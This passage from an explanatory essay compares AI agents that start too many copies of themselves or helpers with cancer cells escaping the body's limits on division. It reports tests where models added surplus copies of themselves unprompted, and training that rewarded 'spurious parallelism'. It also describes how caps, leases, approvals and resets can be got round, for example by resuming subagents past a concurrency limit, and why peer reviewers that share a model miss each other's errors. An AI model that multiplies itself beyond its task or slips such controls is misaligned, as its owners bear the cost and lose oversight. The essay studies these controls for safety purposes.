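All the models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where the researchers work, had already assessed the same 18 models in July 2025 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It rated most of them green for self-replication, meaning the risk was manageable in routine use, and some reasoning models yellow, which calls for stronger safeguards.

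That is a milder verdict on the same models. It also makes reasoning look like a risk factor, whereas the later study associated reasoning with less overuse. Both findings can be true because the first compares different models and the second compares modes of one model. In the July experiment, agents could keep their service available by adding copies in place. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added a scenario with the threat of termination. All of this work comes from one laboratory, so it is not independent confirmation.

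There is even less evidence from outside the laboratory. Zhang, Yu and colleagues mention a misconfigured agent that added copies indefinitely on a user's cluster, but give no source or details. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models copied themselves to other machines in tests, but a model that can copy itself does not necessarily start more copies than its work needs.

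The study also counted copies rather than their cost. A copy of an open model needs its own set of weights and the processors to run them, while a copy of a proprietary agent is only a small program that calls the developer's servers. Twenty surplus copies could therefore be a serious expense for an owner running an open model but barely noticeable to an owner of a proprietary agent, at least until the copies start making calls.

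### Training agents to start helpers

An agent may also start helpers readily because its developer trained it to. The Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately trained Kimi K2.5 to do this. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the method, a form of reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely).

Only the orchestrator learns. Its subagents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, because a correct final answer does not show that every subagent did well, and training all of them together would make it hard to tell whose decisions had helped. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

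*r* = λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

- *r*(parallel) rewards starting subagents.
- *r*(finish) rewards subtasks that the subagents complete.
- *r*(performance) rewards success on the whole task.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the first two parts.

Moonshot added the first reward to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself, one step at a time, even when it could delegate. Kimi's launch announcement describes this as a common failure. But rewarding the use of subagents creates the opposite problem, which the technical report calls "spurious parallelism". The orchestrator raises its score by starting many subagents without meaningfully dividing the work. The second reward is meant to prevent this.

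Spurious parallelism is close to what type H does in the 1,000-copy example, because in both cases the number of helpers rises for a reason other than their usefulness. Training reinforced whatever earned the reward, so this could happen without any orchestrator wanting more helpers or defying an instruction. The report's explanation of the reward doesn't include a rate for this failure, so it is unclear how quickly or how often it appeared.

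Rewarding completed subtasks only partly solves the problem, because a trivial subtask is easy to complete. Moonshot therefore reduces both weights to zero during training, so that the final model is optimised for the result of the whole task.

The training also limits time, but it measures time in a way that largely ignores surplus helpers. It counts "critical steps":

critical steps = Σ (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

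The sum runs over the stages of the task. Suppose a search takes one agent 60 steps working alone. If the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, and each does 20 steps, the total is 61 steps but only 21 are critical. If it starts seven more subagents that repeat the same searches, the total rises to 201 steps, but still only 21 are critical.

The seven extra subagents neither improve nor worsen the result under this measure, but an owner pays for all 201 steps. K2.5's wider training included a separate reward for saving tokens, which may have partly offset this.

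The method improved results on tasks that suit parallel work. With subagents, K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% without them. On WideSearch, which requires gathering many pieces of information, its score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. During training, accuracy rose along with the number of subagents working in parallel, so much of the extra copying was probably useful.

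However, Moonshot chose training problems that favoured parallel work, although the prompts did not tell the model to delegate. The published tests also favour parallel work, so they can't show how many helpers K2.5 would start for a job that one agent could do just as well.

K2.5 did less well in independent tests by Gao and colleagues, ranking ninth of ten orchestrators in average accuracy. It may have been at a disadvantage because it had trained with a different set of subagent models from the one used in the tests. The researchers also found that weaker orchestrators often caused redundant work that raised costs without improving results.

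### Who teaches an agent to stop?

Moonshot's rewards address when to start subagents. Training an agent to recognise when it has done enough seems much rarer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 84 works available by May 4, 2026, and divided an orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which subagent to give a task to, how to communicate, how to combine results, and when to stop. Several works trained one or more of the first four, but none explicitly trained the decision to stop. Their systems stopped when an outside check found the answer correct or after a fixed number of steps.

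One researcher selected the works in the survey, and only 49 of the 84 are directly about reinforcement learning. Companies may also train stopping decisions without publishing the method. "Stopping" here means ending the whole task, which is not quite the same as declining to start another helper.

Zhang found no work that gives an orchestrator credit for deciding not to start a subagent. Such a decision is hard to credit because a subagent that never ran leaves no result to evaluate. If an orchestrator starts five subagents and succeeds, no one can tell from the record of that run whether two would have been enough.

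Moonshot's training runs the same problem several times, which allows some comparison between runs. But if a run with two helpers and a run with five both succeed, they earn the same reward unless the reward also counts the resources used. The survey's fairly simple remedy for the stopping decision is to add an explicit option to stop and train it on the value of the result minus a penalty for the resources used.

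A different part of Kimi's training suggests that models can learn this kind of restraint. Moonshot's Toggle method alternates between training phases in which the model must keep its output within a budget and phases in which it can write more. On an earlier model, K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25 to 30% with almost no loss of performance. Moonshot alternated the phases because models trained only on rigid budgets often failed to use extra tokens well. A method for restraining subagents might face a similar trade-off, since an orchestrator trained always to use few subagents could fail on a task that needs many.

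The number of subagents that an agent can run is growing quickly. Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100, and Zhang reports that its successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300. An owner may want that many for a large job, but a small error in judging how many to start has larger consequences when the limit is higher.

### Excess copying is not yet evolution

Researchers have observed individual agents starting more copies of themselves than a task required. Several models did this in the overloaded-service test, where they had no instruction to copy themselves and no rule against it. The trials were short and used older models, so they show that this can happen but not how common it is in ordinary use.

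Moonshot also deliberately trained its model to start helpers. Its account of spurious parallelism indicates that such training can lead a model to start more helpers than are useful. Whether any of that excess remained in the finished model is unknown.

None of these studies observed selection for copying across generations. In the overloaded-service test, the researchers started each trial with a single agent and counted the copies it made. They did not introduce variants that could compete, or follow what the copies did next. In Moonshot's training, rewarded behaviour became more common, which is a kind of selection among behaviours, but the subagents were fixed and had no successors.

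Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market did not test this either, because the researchers' scheme determined which agents to copy. A direct test would have to let the agents' own choices determine how many successors they leave, and run for enough generations to see whether agents more inclined to start successors take over.

An owner can tell whether a surplus of agents comes from a shared trained habit or from selection by checking whether the mix of configurations changes over time. If every copy of a model has the same trained habit of starting too many helpers, the population will be too large from the first generation, but the mix will stay the same. Correcting the instructions or the training could then be enough. If the population starts at a sensible size and the configurations that start helpers more readily make up a growing share of it, the habit is spreading by selection.

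## Which of the body's limits on cell division could limit copying?

When selection is spreading a copying habit, the owner has to change how copying works. Animal bodies have a similar problem with their cells and limit cell division in several ways. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* distinguishes limits that work inside each cell, such as the controls on its division cycle, from limits that depend on signals from its surroundings. Similarly, an agent's copying can be limited by the agent itself or by the software that runs it. Even an obedient agent can misjudge how many helpers it needs, but a cap enforced by the software would still limit the number.

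Four of the body's limits have fairly clear counterparts in software. The table ranks them from best to worst by how well they counter selection among obedient copies.

| Limit in the body | Counterpart for agents | Effect on selection | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New cells come from a protected original | Every helper starts from a checked master | Copies can't pass on their differences | The owner loses what copies learn |
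| Cells need outside permission to divide | Approvals and budgets held outside the agent | Readiness to copy brings no extra successors, if the decisions are good | Attention and delay |
| Cells die unless something keeps them alive | Leases that expire | Lineages end, but those that copy readily still grow larger | Some useful work stops early |
| Cells can divide only so many times | Caps on depth and number | Selection has less room or time, but the same types still win | Large jobs wait or stay unfinished |

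### Counting divisions

Counters are the weakest of the four but probably the most common in current software. In the body, the counter is the telomere, a long stretch of repeated DNA at each end of a chromosome. A cell cannot copy the end of a DNA strand, so its telomeres shorten with each division. Once they are too short, the exposed ends trigger the same response as broken DNA, and the cell permanently stops dividing, a state called senescence. In the early 1960s, Leonard Hayflick found that human cells in a dish stop dividing after about fifty doublings, a limit now called the Hayflick limit.

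A limit of fifty doublings is loose, since it would let one cell become 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, cells, nearly 30 times as many as an adult body contains. The limit works much better when combined with cell death. If 40% of new cells die before they can divide, each generation is only 1.2 times as large as the last, and fifty generations produce about 9,000 cells. *A deterministic model for the occurrence and dynamics of multiple mutations* (Werner, Dingli and Traulsen, 2013) treats telomeres as one of several constraints that together make a cell unlikely to collect many mutations.

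Cells can also get around the counter by producing telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens telomeres. Germ cells and many stem cells produce it because tissues that renew themselves for decades need some cells that can divide more often. Other cells carry the telomerase gene but keep it mostly switched off, and most cancers switch it back on.

For agents, the closest equivalent is a cap on depth, the number of levels of helpers below the first agent. If each agent starts *b* helpers and the cap is *d* levels, the total is

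1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ = (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(*b* − 1)

If each agent has five helpers, a depth cap of 3 allows 156 agents, and a cap of 10 allows about 12 million. The owner therefore needs to set a very low depth cap or also cap the total number of agents.

Several current systems do both. *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives the defaults for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name that uses up to 16 subagents to answer difficult questions by searching the web or a set of documents. The Codex figures in the table date from June 2026.

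| System | Levels of helpers | Cap on number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 1 | 6 open at once |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 running at once, no cap on the total in a session |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active helpers per agent |
| ArcticSwarm | 1 | 16 in total for each question |

These defaults differ more than they seem to. OpenClaw's two limits together would allow 3,906 agents at once, including the first. OpenAI recommends keeping Codex at one level, because a higher setting "can turn broad delegation instructions into repeated fan-out". Claude Code's limit is three levels, down from five in an earlier version of its documentation. A subagent at the lowest level lacks the tool for starting others, so it has to do the work itself.

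Claude Code's cap on the number of subagents running at once is easier to get around. According to Anthropic, an attempt to start a 21st subagent fails, and the error message includes an instruction not to try again. But a finished subagent can be resumed without a check against the limit, so more than 20 can run at once. The limit doesn't apply in sessions that use the ultracode setting. Larger automated jobs, called workflows, have their own caps. *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* lists these as 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run, and describes the second as a guard against runaway loops.

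ArcticSwarm's cap is stricter because it limits the total number of subagents started for a question. A program, not an agent, starts and counts them, including those that only review others' work. After the sixteenth, new tasks wait until an existing subagent is free. Under Claude Code's limit of 20 at once, an agent could keep starting short-lived subagents as earlier ones finished, which ArcticSwarm's cap would prevent.

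ArcticSwarm performed well under the cap. Using the open model Qwen 3.5-27B, it answered 82.6% of 830 research questions correctly, while a rival system, MiroFlow, answered 70.6% with the same model, tools and limits. Those limits included the cap, so the comparison doesn't show how much a higher cap would have helped.

Capping the number of agents does little to limit selection, because type H can take over a population of fixed size. Capping depth does more because it limits the number of generations. For example, a configuration that starts five helpers wherever another starts two has a 98-fold advantage after five levels, but only about a 16-fold advantage after three. But a generation limit as high as the Hayflick limit would not stop type H, which reaches half the population in 48 cycles.

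A depth counter also resets to zero in each new session. If an agent saves a habit in a skill file or a subagent's definition, later sessions can inherit the habit without the count. The effect is much like that of telomerase in a tumour, although no agent has tampered with the counter.

### Death by default

Bodies also limit growth by killing cells. In apoptosis, a cell shrinks, takes apart its own contents and breaks into small packages that other cells absorb. One important trigger is p53, the protein that the gene TP53 encodes. DNA damage raises the level of p53, which switches on genes that pause division while the cell makes repairs. If the damage is too severe, p53 can start apoptosis instead. Aktipis and colleagues add that bodies have mechanisms that trigger apoptosis or senescence when cells start to multiply.

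These mechanisms work only if something in the cell detects the problem. In 1992, the biologist Martin Raff described a limit that does not require detection. Some mammalian cells seem to die unless signals from other cells keep them alive, so a cell that ends up in the wrong tissue dies because it receives no such signals. A limited supply of signals would also limit the number of cells. Raff had evidence for only some types of cell and left open how general the rule was.

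Cancers often escape the body's limits on cell division through mutations in TP53, which is why extra copies of the gene may help protect elephants. The gene can also fail without being mutated. Aktipis and colleagues describe a leukaemia-like cancer of clams and related animals in which the cells make too much of another protein, which traps p53, the protein TP53 encodes, outside the nucleus, where it cannot work. In some populations of softshell clams, up to 95% of the animals have the disease in autumn, compared with about 10% the rest of the year.

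Roy Sterritt and Mike Hinchey brought the idea to software in *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, which proposed a self-destruct mechanism for software agents. *Apoptotic Computing*, a later chapter, gives the project's long-term goal as "Programmed Death by Default for Computer-Based Systems". In the weaker form, a controller orders an agent to destroy itself. In the stronger form, the agent destroys itself whenever a regular "stay alive" signal stops. The stronger form is safer because an order to self-destruct might not arrive, or an adaptive agent could learn to ignore it. In a proposed swarm of small spacecraft, for example, a controlling craft would stop sending the signal to a damaged worker and request a replacement.

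The idea suits obedient agents because it does not depend on catching them doing something wrong. Michael Greenberg and colleagues, who first proposed self-destruction as a safeguard for agents that move between computers, told a story about network operators who retired a computer and a few years later gave its name to a new one. The new computer then received old e-mail, much of it three years old. Greenberg's team worried that agents with valid credentials could also arrive late and faithfully carry out work that no longer made sense.

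A simple modern version is a lease, which lets an agent run for a limited time unless someone renews it. Current tools mostly have fixed timers instead:

- Codex gives each worker in a batch job 30 minutes by default.
- ArcticSwarm limits each subagent to 200 turns and each question to a fixed deadline.
- OpenClaw has a time limit for helpers that the user can switch off by setting it to zero.
- GitHub, which hosts software projects, lets users set a "stop-after" time for its agentic workflows, automated jobs that AI agents carry out. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, runs that start after that time can be cancelled immediately.

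An agent that has stopped may be restarted, however. Claude can resume a subagent that stopped at its turn limit, with its full history, which Claude Code keeps for 30 days by default. If the user stopped the subagent, Claude Code at first blocks messages from Claude that would restart it.

### How many descendants an expiring copy leaves

Leases help because copies that stop sooner have less time to start successors. Suppose each copy leaves an average of *m* successors before it expires. One founder then has *m* successors in the next generation, *m*² in the one after that, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total, including the founder, is

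1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

The expected total is 10 copies when *m* is 0.9 and 100 when *m* is 0.99. If *m* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit.

When *m* is near 1, a small difference in copying has a very large effect on family size. If type L leaves an average of 0.9 successors and type H leaves 10% more, H's average is 0.99 and its expected family size is ten times as large. If slightly longer leases raised L's average to 0.92, H's would be about 1.01, and some of its families might never die out. If much shorter leases lowered the averages to 0.5 for L and 0.55 for H, the expected family sizes would be 2.0 and 2.2. An owner therefore needs to keep *m* well below 1 for the configuration that copies most readily, not just for the average one.

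Individual families can also be much larger than the average. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of a family's total size is 30 copies when *m* is 0.9 and almost 1,000 when *m* is 0.99. An owner who had seen only a few families might badly underestimate the largest ones.

Letting each run start at most one other prevents branching, and GitHub's default dispatch limit is one. But a chain in which every run starts another has an *m* of exactly 1 and could continue indefinitely, so it also needs an expiry date.

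Expiry ends every lineage if *m* stays below 1, but the owner usually needs new copies afterwards. Suppose H makes up 1% of the founders, and each H founder's lineage averages 100 copies while each L founder's averages 10. If the owner chooses the next founders at random from all the copies that ran, H will make up about 9% of the founders in the second round and just over half in the third. Expiry by default can therefore speed up selection if the owner draws replacements from the same population.

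The rule for renewing leases can cause a similar problem. If an owner renewed the lease of any copy with unfinished work, copies that keep opening follow-up tasks would always qualify. Raff suggested that the body's survival signals might help select the fittest cells. For agents, fitness in this sense would depend entirely on the renewal rule.

### Permission to divide

An owner can control which copies get successors instead of waiting for copies to expire. Healthy animal cells generally need growth factors to divide. These are proteins that other cells release and that attach to receptors on the cell's surface. Crowding also limits division. Normal cells in a dish stop dividing when they form a continuous layer, which biologists call contact inhibition. Together these controls tie a cell's division to the needs of its tissue.

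A cancer can escape this limit if a mutation permanently switches on a growth factor receptor or the chain of proteins that relays its signal. FGFR3, the gene mutated in the largest eyelid clones, encodes one such receptor. Some cancer cells also make the growth factors they respond to, so they don't need to receive them from other cells.

For an agent, the equivalent of a growth signal is approval from a person or program outside it. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that the first time a workflow triggers, the software shows the user what is about to run and asks for confirmation. Administrators can also switch workflows off. Claude can delegate to ordinary subagents without being asked, so approval limits large jobs and risky actions more than it limits each new subagent.

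Both major coding agents handle approval outside the model to some extent. In Claude Code, a message from one agent doesn't count as the user's approval for another, and a subagent's report comes with a notice that any approval it claims has no authority. These rules should prevent agents from supplying their own approval, which is the equivalent of a cell's growth signal.

If a user relaxes Codex's permission settings during a session, the change applies to new subagents even when their own definitions are stricter, so one choice can affect many subagents the user never considered. But when nobody is available to approve an action, Codex blocks it and reports an error to the parent agent.

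A shared budget works more like contact inhibition, because each additional helper leaves less for the others. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that makes all of an agent's helpers share one allowance of tokens. The sample configuration allows 100,000 tokens, and the software aborts the turn when they run out. The count includes repeated input, which costs 90% less than new input, so the allowance limits total activity rather than spending.

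The budget limits the total number of tokens but doesn't direct them to the most useful helpers. If each helper needs 10,000 tokens, Vaughan's sample budget is enough for ten. Suppose one branch of the work starts five helpers for every two that another starts. The first branch will get about seven of the ten, whether or not its work is more valuable. Separate budgets for each branch would remove that advantage, but the owner would need to know in advance how many tokens each branch should get.

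Approval has the same weakness if the person giving it can't tell which requests are worthwhile. If the owner of the 1,000 copies approves 90% of H's follow-up tasks at random, H leaves 1.09 successors instead of 1.1 and reaches half the population after 53 cycles instead of 48. Approving only half delays this to 94 cycles. The owner has to reject all the needless tasks to remove the advantage. If the owner judges tasks by their written descriptions, selection will favour configurations that describe their tasks persuasively, even if none of them does so on purpose.

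Outside permission still ranks above leases and counters because good decisions about who gets successors can reverse selection while leaving the copies free to learn. Its main drawback is the attention it requires. At the start of the example, ten H copies together open about one follow-up task per cycle. By cycle 48, 495 H copies open about 50, so checking them all takes much more work just when checking is most needed. A steady rise in requests would at least give the owner an early warning.

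### Copying only from a protected original

Making new copies from a protected original works even if the owner can't tell which copies deserve successors. The germ line is the body's clearest example. Only germ cells pass to the next generation, so even the most successful clone of skin cells dies with the body.

Stem cells provide a similar protection within a single body, as Cairns argued. In 2003, Martin Nowak, Franziska Michor and Yoh Iwasa modelled a tissue as a line of cells with one stem cell at one end. When a cell divides, the new cell pushes those ahead of it along the line, and the last one falls off the other end. Even if a mutant further along divides quickly, new cells from behind eventually push all its descendants out. Only a mutation in the stem cell can take over the whole line. *Cancer Evolution* describes this as reducing the number of cells at risk from *N*, the length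 of the line, to one.

*Patterns of Proliferative Activity in the Colonic Crypt Determine Crypt Stability* found the same pattern in a model of the colon's crypts, as long as no cells died inside them. In a well-mixed population, by contrast, any cell could take over. In a simulation in *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution*, mutations that help a cell survive or divide built up in tissue without a hierarchy, but not in the non-stem cells of tissue where cells matured in stages. A tissue with more stages also needs fewer stem cells. If the number of cells doubles at each of ten stages, one stem cell is enough for about 1,000 mature cells.

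A hierarchy also reduces the number of mutations that arise in the first place. Derényi and Szöllősi (2017), in *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism to limit the accumulation*, calculated how many divisions separate a tissue's original stem cell from its last mature cell. A stem cell that produced a million mature cells one at a time would need about a million divisions. With enough intermediate cell types, each dividing more slowly the closer it is to the stem cell, the maximum along any line of descent can be as low as

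log₂(*N*) + 2

where *N* is the number of mature cells produced per stem cell. For a million cells, that is about 22. The stem cell itself would divide only about 1.4 times on average after the tissue had matured. The model leaves out selection between cells, so it shows only how a hierarchy can slow the supply of mutations.

Derényi and Szöllősi also note that, in the data on 31 tissues behind the "bad luck" hypothesis, a tissue with 100 times as many stem-cell divisions has only about ten times as much cancer. Tissues with more divisions therefore seem to have better protection for each division. Hierarchies could be part of the reason, but the pattern doesn't rule out other defences.

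The protection fails when a mutation occurs in a stem cell or keeps another cell from being shed. In the colon, the gene APC regulates shedding, and its loss is a common early step towards cancer. Small groups of stem cells are also more exposed to chance, which has more influence on which cells take over. Hindersin, Werner and colleagues (2016), in *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?*, point out that a structure that keeps advantageous mutations from spreading usually also lets more harmful ones accumulate. Demeter, Derényi and Szöllősi (2022), in *Trade-off between reducing mutational accumulation and increasing commitment to differentiation*, argue that tissues also have to balance limiting cell divisions against committing cells firmly to maturing, so no single layout is best for both.

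### Starting agents from a checked master

An owner can imitate the germ line by starting every helper from a checked master configuration and, when the helper finishes, discarding what it learned. Differences that arise during work are then not passed on. In the Price equation, the transmission term cancels the selection term, because the next generation is the same no matter which helpers had the most successors.

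In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman explored such resets for software models of human brains. He imagined groups of copies whose members would accept deletion to serve their shared aims. The owner of a saved copy could test its loyalties thoroughly, run many duplicates of it briefly, and replace each one with a fresh duplicate before its values could change. Shulman also thought this would raise productivity, since each task could go to a copy saved at its most alert.

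Current coding agents have some of these safeguards. Claude Code starts ordinary subagents fresh, and it lets administrators install definitions that override any others with the same name, which is close to having a protected master copy. But when Claude edits an ordinary definition file, the next subagent to start uses the edited version, and subagents with persistent memory start with up to 200 lines of notes that earlier ones wrote.

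A new agent can also pick up information from other agents through its task message. ArcticSwarm's orchestrator marks some search tasks as isolated, so that the subagents doing them can't read what others have found. A new subagent took on 98.3% of the isolated tasks, but in 14.8% of them the task text named a possible answer that another agent had already posted. The leaked information was about the question rather than how to work, but advice to start more helpers could spread the same way. An owner who wants a full reset therefore has to control the task message as well as the master.

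Resetting only some successors can be enough to stop a type with a small advantage from spreading, just as type H cannot spread if one in eleven of its successors reverts. In general, a type that leaves *a* times as many successors as the others cannot spread if at least 1 − 1/*a* of its successors start from the master. For a type that leaves twice as many, that fraction is half.

Regular resets also limit how far the population can drift. If the owner of the 1,000 copies restores the original mix every ten cycles, H's share rises from 1% to about 2.6% and then returns to 1%. Total output never falls below about 995 units.

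### What resets cost

Resets remove everything the copies have learned, including useful habits as well as harmful ones. Suppose each copy in the 1,000-copy example learns to do 1% more useful work per cycle and passes that on. After 48 cycles, the improvement reaches 61%. Even with H at half the population, total output would be about 1,450 units. An owner who reset every copy in every cycle would prevent the drift but still have an output of only about 1,000 units, almost a third less.

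The result depends on the rate of learning. If copies improved by only 0.1% per cycle, output without resets would be about 945 units after 48 cycles, so resets would be the better choice. Resets make the most sense for routine work that copies already do well, where more experience would add little.

Competition between owners could make resets harder to maintain. Shulman expected that strong competition could force owners to adopt changes that raised productivity, even at some risk to a copy's values. An owner whose resets discarded useful learning might similarly fall behind one who kept it.

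A compromise is to update the master only occasionally, with tested improvements. Shulman described a version in which an owner trains thousands or millions of copies in different ways, tests them, and uses the best performers as the template for the next generation. This brings back selection, but what spreads now depends on the owner's test. If the test selects for the wrong thing, the master will gradually get worse.

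Updating the master also concentrates the risk. Suppose the owner replaces it every ten cycles with the configuration of one copy chosen at random. H makes up 2.6% of the population at the first update, so there is a 2.6% chance that H becomes the master and every new copy inherits its habit. Hindersin and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in small groups of stem cells. Similarly, people who inherit a faulty copy of TP53 carry the fault in every cell, which greatly raises their risk of cancer.

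The owner can reduce this risk by checking each new master carefully before using it. The check should include counting the helpers the master starts on jobs of different sizes, because a test of finished work alone could miss a copying habit. Checking masters is much more practical than checking the whole population, since the owner examines one configuration every ten cycles instead of 1,000 copies every cycle.

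## Can copies police one another, and what does policing select for?

Even if an owner checks each new master, a thousand copies may run between updates with no person watching most of them. The owner could ask the copies to watch each other. Similarly, some cells in the body find and remove other cells. In *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution*, Salzet (2026) calls this "extrinsic policing", as opposed to the controls inside each cell.

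### How cells police other cells

In immune surveillance, white blood cells called T cells inspect fragments of protein that other cells display on their surface. They kill cells whose fragments look foreign, and a mutated gene can produce such a fragment. In the early 2000s, Gavin Dunn, Lloyd Old and Robert Schreiber argued that the immune system also shapes the tumours it fails to destroy. They called the whole process immunoediting and divided it into three phases:

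1. Elimination: immune cells recognise and kill most of the abnormal cells.
2. Equilibrium: some abnormal cells survive, and the immune system keeps their number down without removing them. This can last for years, and the cells keep mutating.
3. Escape: variants that immune cells cannot recognise or kill grow into a detectable tumour.

Schreiber's group had tested this by giving a carcinogen to normal mice and to mice without working T cells. The second group got more tumours. The researchers then transplanted tumours from both groups into normal mice, which rejected about 40% of the tumours from immunodeficient mice but none from normal mice. Tumours that had grown under immune surveillance had apparently lost the features that the immune system could recognise.

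A case from 2003 illustrates the equilibrium phase. Two people received kidneys from a donor who had had surgery for melanoma 16 years earlier and seemed cured. Both were taking drugs that suppress the immune system, and both developed melanoma from the donor's cells.

Ordinary tissue cells also police each other, through a process called cell competition. In 1975, Ginés Morata and Pedro Ripoll studied fruit flies with a mutation that slows cell growth. Flies made up entirely of such cells can survive, but the same cells die out when they grow next to normal ones. Later experiments on sheets of mammalian cells found that normal cells squeeze out a lone cell in which the cancer gene Ras is switched on, but that the cell stays in place if all its neighbours also have Ras switched on.

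Cell competition depends on how a cell compares with its neighbours, so it can fail once an abnormal type is common. It can also favour abnormal cells over normal ones. For example, fly cells with extra copies of Myc, a gene that promotes growth, kill the normal cells around them. The body benefits when the winners are less dangerous than the cells they displace, as NOTCH1 clones may be in the oesophagus, but competition does not ensure that they are.

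### When restraint by peers pays

In 1995 Steven Frank, who later wrote *Dynamics of Cancer*, published a model of when natural selection favours policing. Each member of a group competes with an intensity *z* between 0 and 1. Competing harder brings a larger share of what the group produces but reduces the total. If *z̄* is the group's average, a member's fitness is

*w* = (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*)

Selection settles at *z* = 1 − *r*, where *r* is the relatedness within the group, and the group then achieves a fraction *r* of its potential output. Clones (*r* = 1) show full restraint, while a group with *r* = 1/4 wastes three quarters of its potential output.

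Frank then let each member invest an amount *a* in policing, at a cost of *c* per unit. The group's average investment, *ā*, is the fraction of competition that policing suppresses:

*w* = (*ā* − *ca* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*)(1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*)

Starting from none, policing spreads if

*r* < 1 − *c*

A group that relies on self-restraint achieves a fraction *r* of its potential. A fully policed group has nothing left to compete over and achieves 1 − *c*, losing only what policing uses up. Policing therefore spreads when 1 − *c* is greater than *r*. If policing uses up 10% of output, it spreads at any relatedness below 0.9, although it weakens again as relatedness approaches zero, because the member that polices gives up output while strangers get the benefit.

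Policing is thus least worthwhile among clones, and a body's cells start out as clones. But mutations make the cells less alike as the body grows, so policing is more worthwhile in a large, long-lived body than in a small one.

An owner can instruct copies to police one another rather than wait for policing to evolve, but checking still takes time away from other tasks. Suppose copies get successors according to how many tasks they complete, and the owner tells them all to check each other's work "where appropriate". Copies that check less will complete more tasks and leave more successors, so checking will decline even though every copy follows the instruction. To prevent this, the owner has to give credit for checking as well.

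### Can identical reviewers see each other's mistakes?

A shared origin makes some policing easier for agents than for cells. An agent can compare another copy's instructions, tools and saved notes with the master line by line, whereas a T cell has no complete description of a healthy cell to consult. Because the master is fixed, this comparison works however common a changed configuration becomes. It can't show whether a change is harmful, though. Deciding whether a follow-up task should get its own copy takes judgement, and a reviewer with the same weights may make the same mistake as the copy it is reviewing.

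*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often copies of a model make the same mistake. Two sizes of the open model Qwen3 answered each of 1,171 problems eight times, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. On a test with ten answer options, two wrong answers from the larger model to the same question matched 59% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched about 11% of the time. Matches were more common with reasoning in all ten comparisons across model sizes and tests.

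Reasoning also reduced mistakes. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14%. A reviewer that reasons is therefore wrong less often, but asking more copies of it is less likely to expose its remaining errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 got two of 77 questions wrong on a law school admission test, and a majority vote over five attempts corrected neither.

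A standard formula converts correlation between errors into a loss of evidence. If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

reviewers whose errors are unrelated. However many reviewers the owner adds, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to AI judges that chose the better of two responses. The table covers the same 400 pairs of responses for each group.

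| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (10) | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models (3) | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (3) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five open ones (11) | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

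Together, three of the best models, each from a different company, provided less evidence than one and a half independent judges would. This effective number of judges doesn't measure accuracy, and the three still had the most accurate majority vote. The closest to copies in the study were two judges trained from one Qwen model with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, so by the formula any number of such judges would provide less evidence than three independent ones.

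Using a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Varying the instructions may not help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to make one model's errors on mathematics problems less alike by giving its attempts different strategies, but this did not work.

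*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares pairs of reviews by the same model with pairs by different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus found 43% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer, not a different one. The study used an automated matcher to identify which errors each review had found, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

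### Teams in which nobody checks

Policing also requires copies to look for problems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied whether they do by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. The experiments used five Claude models.

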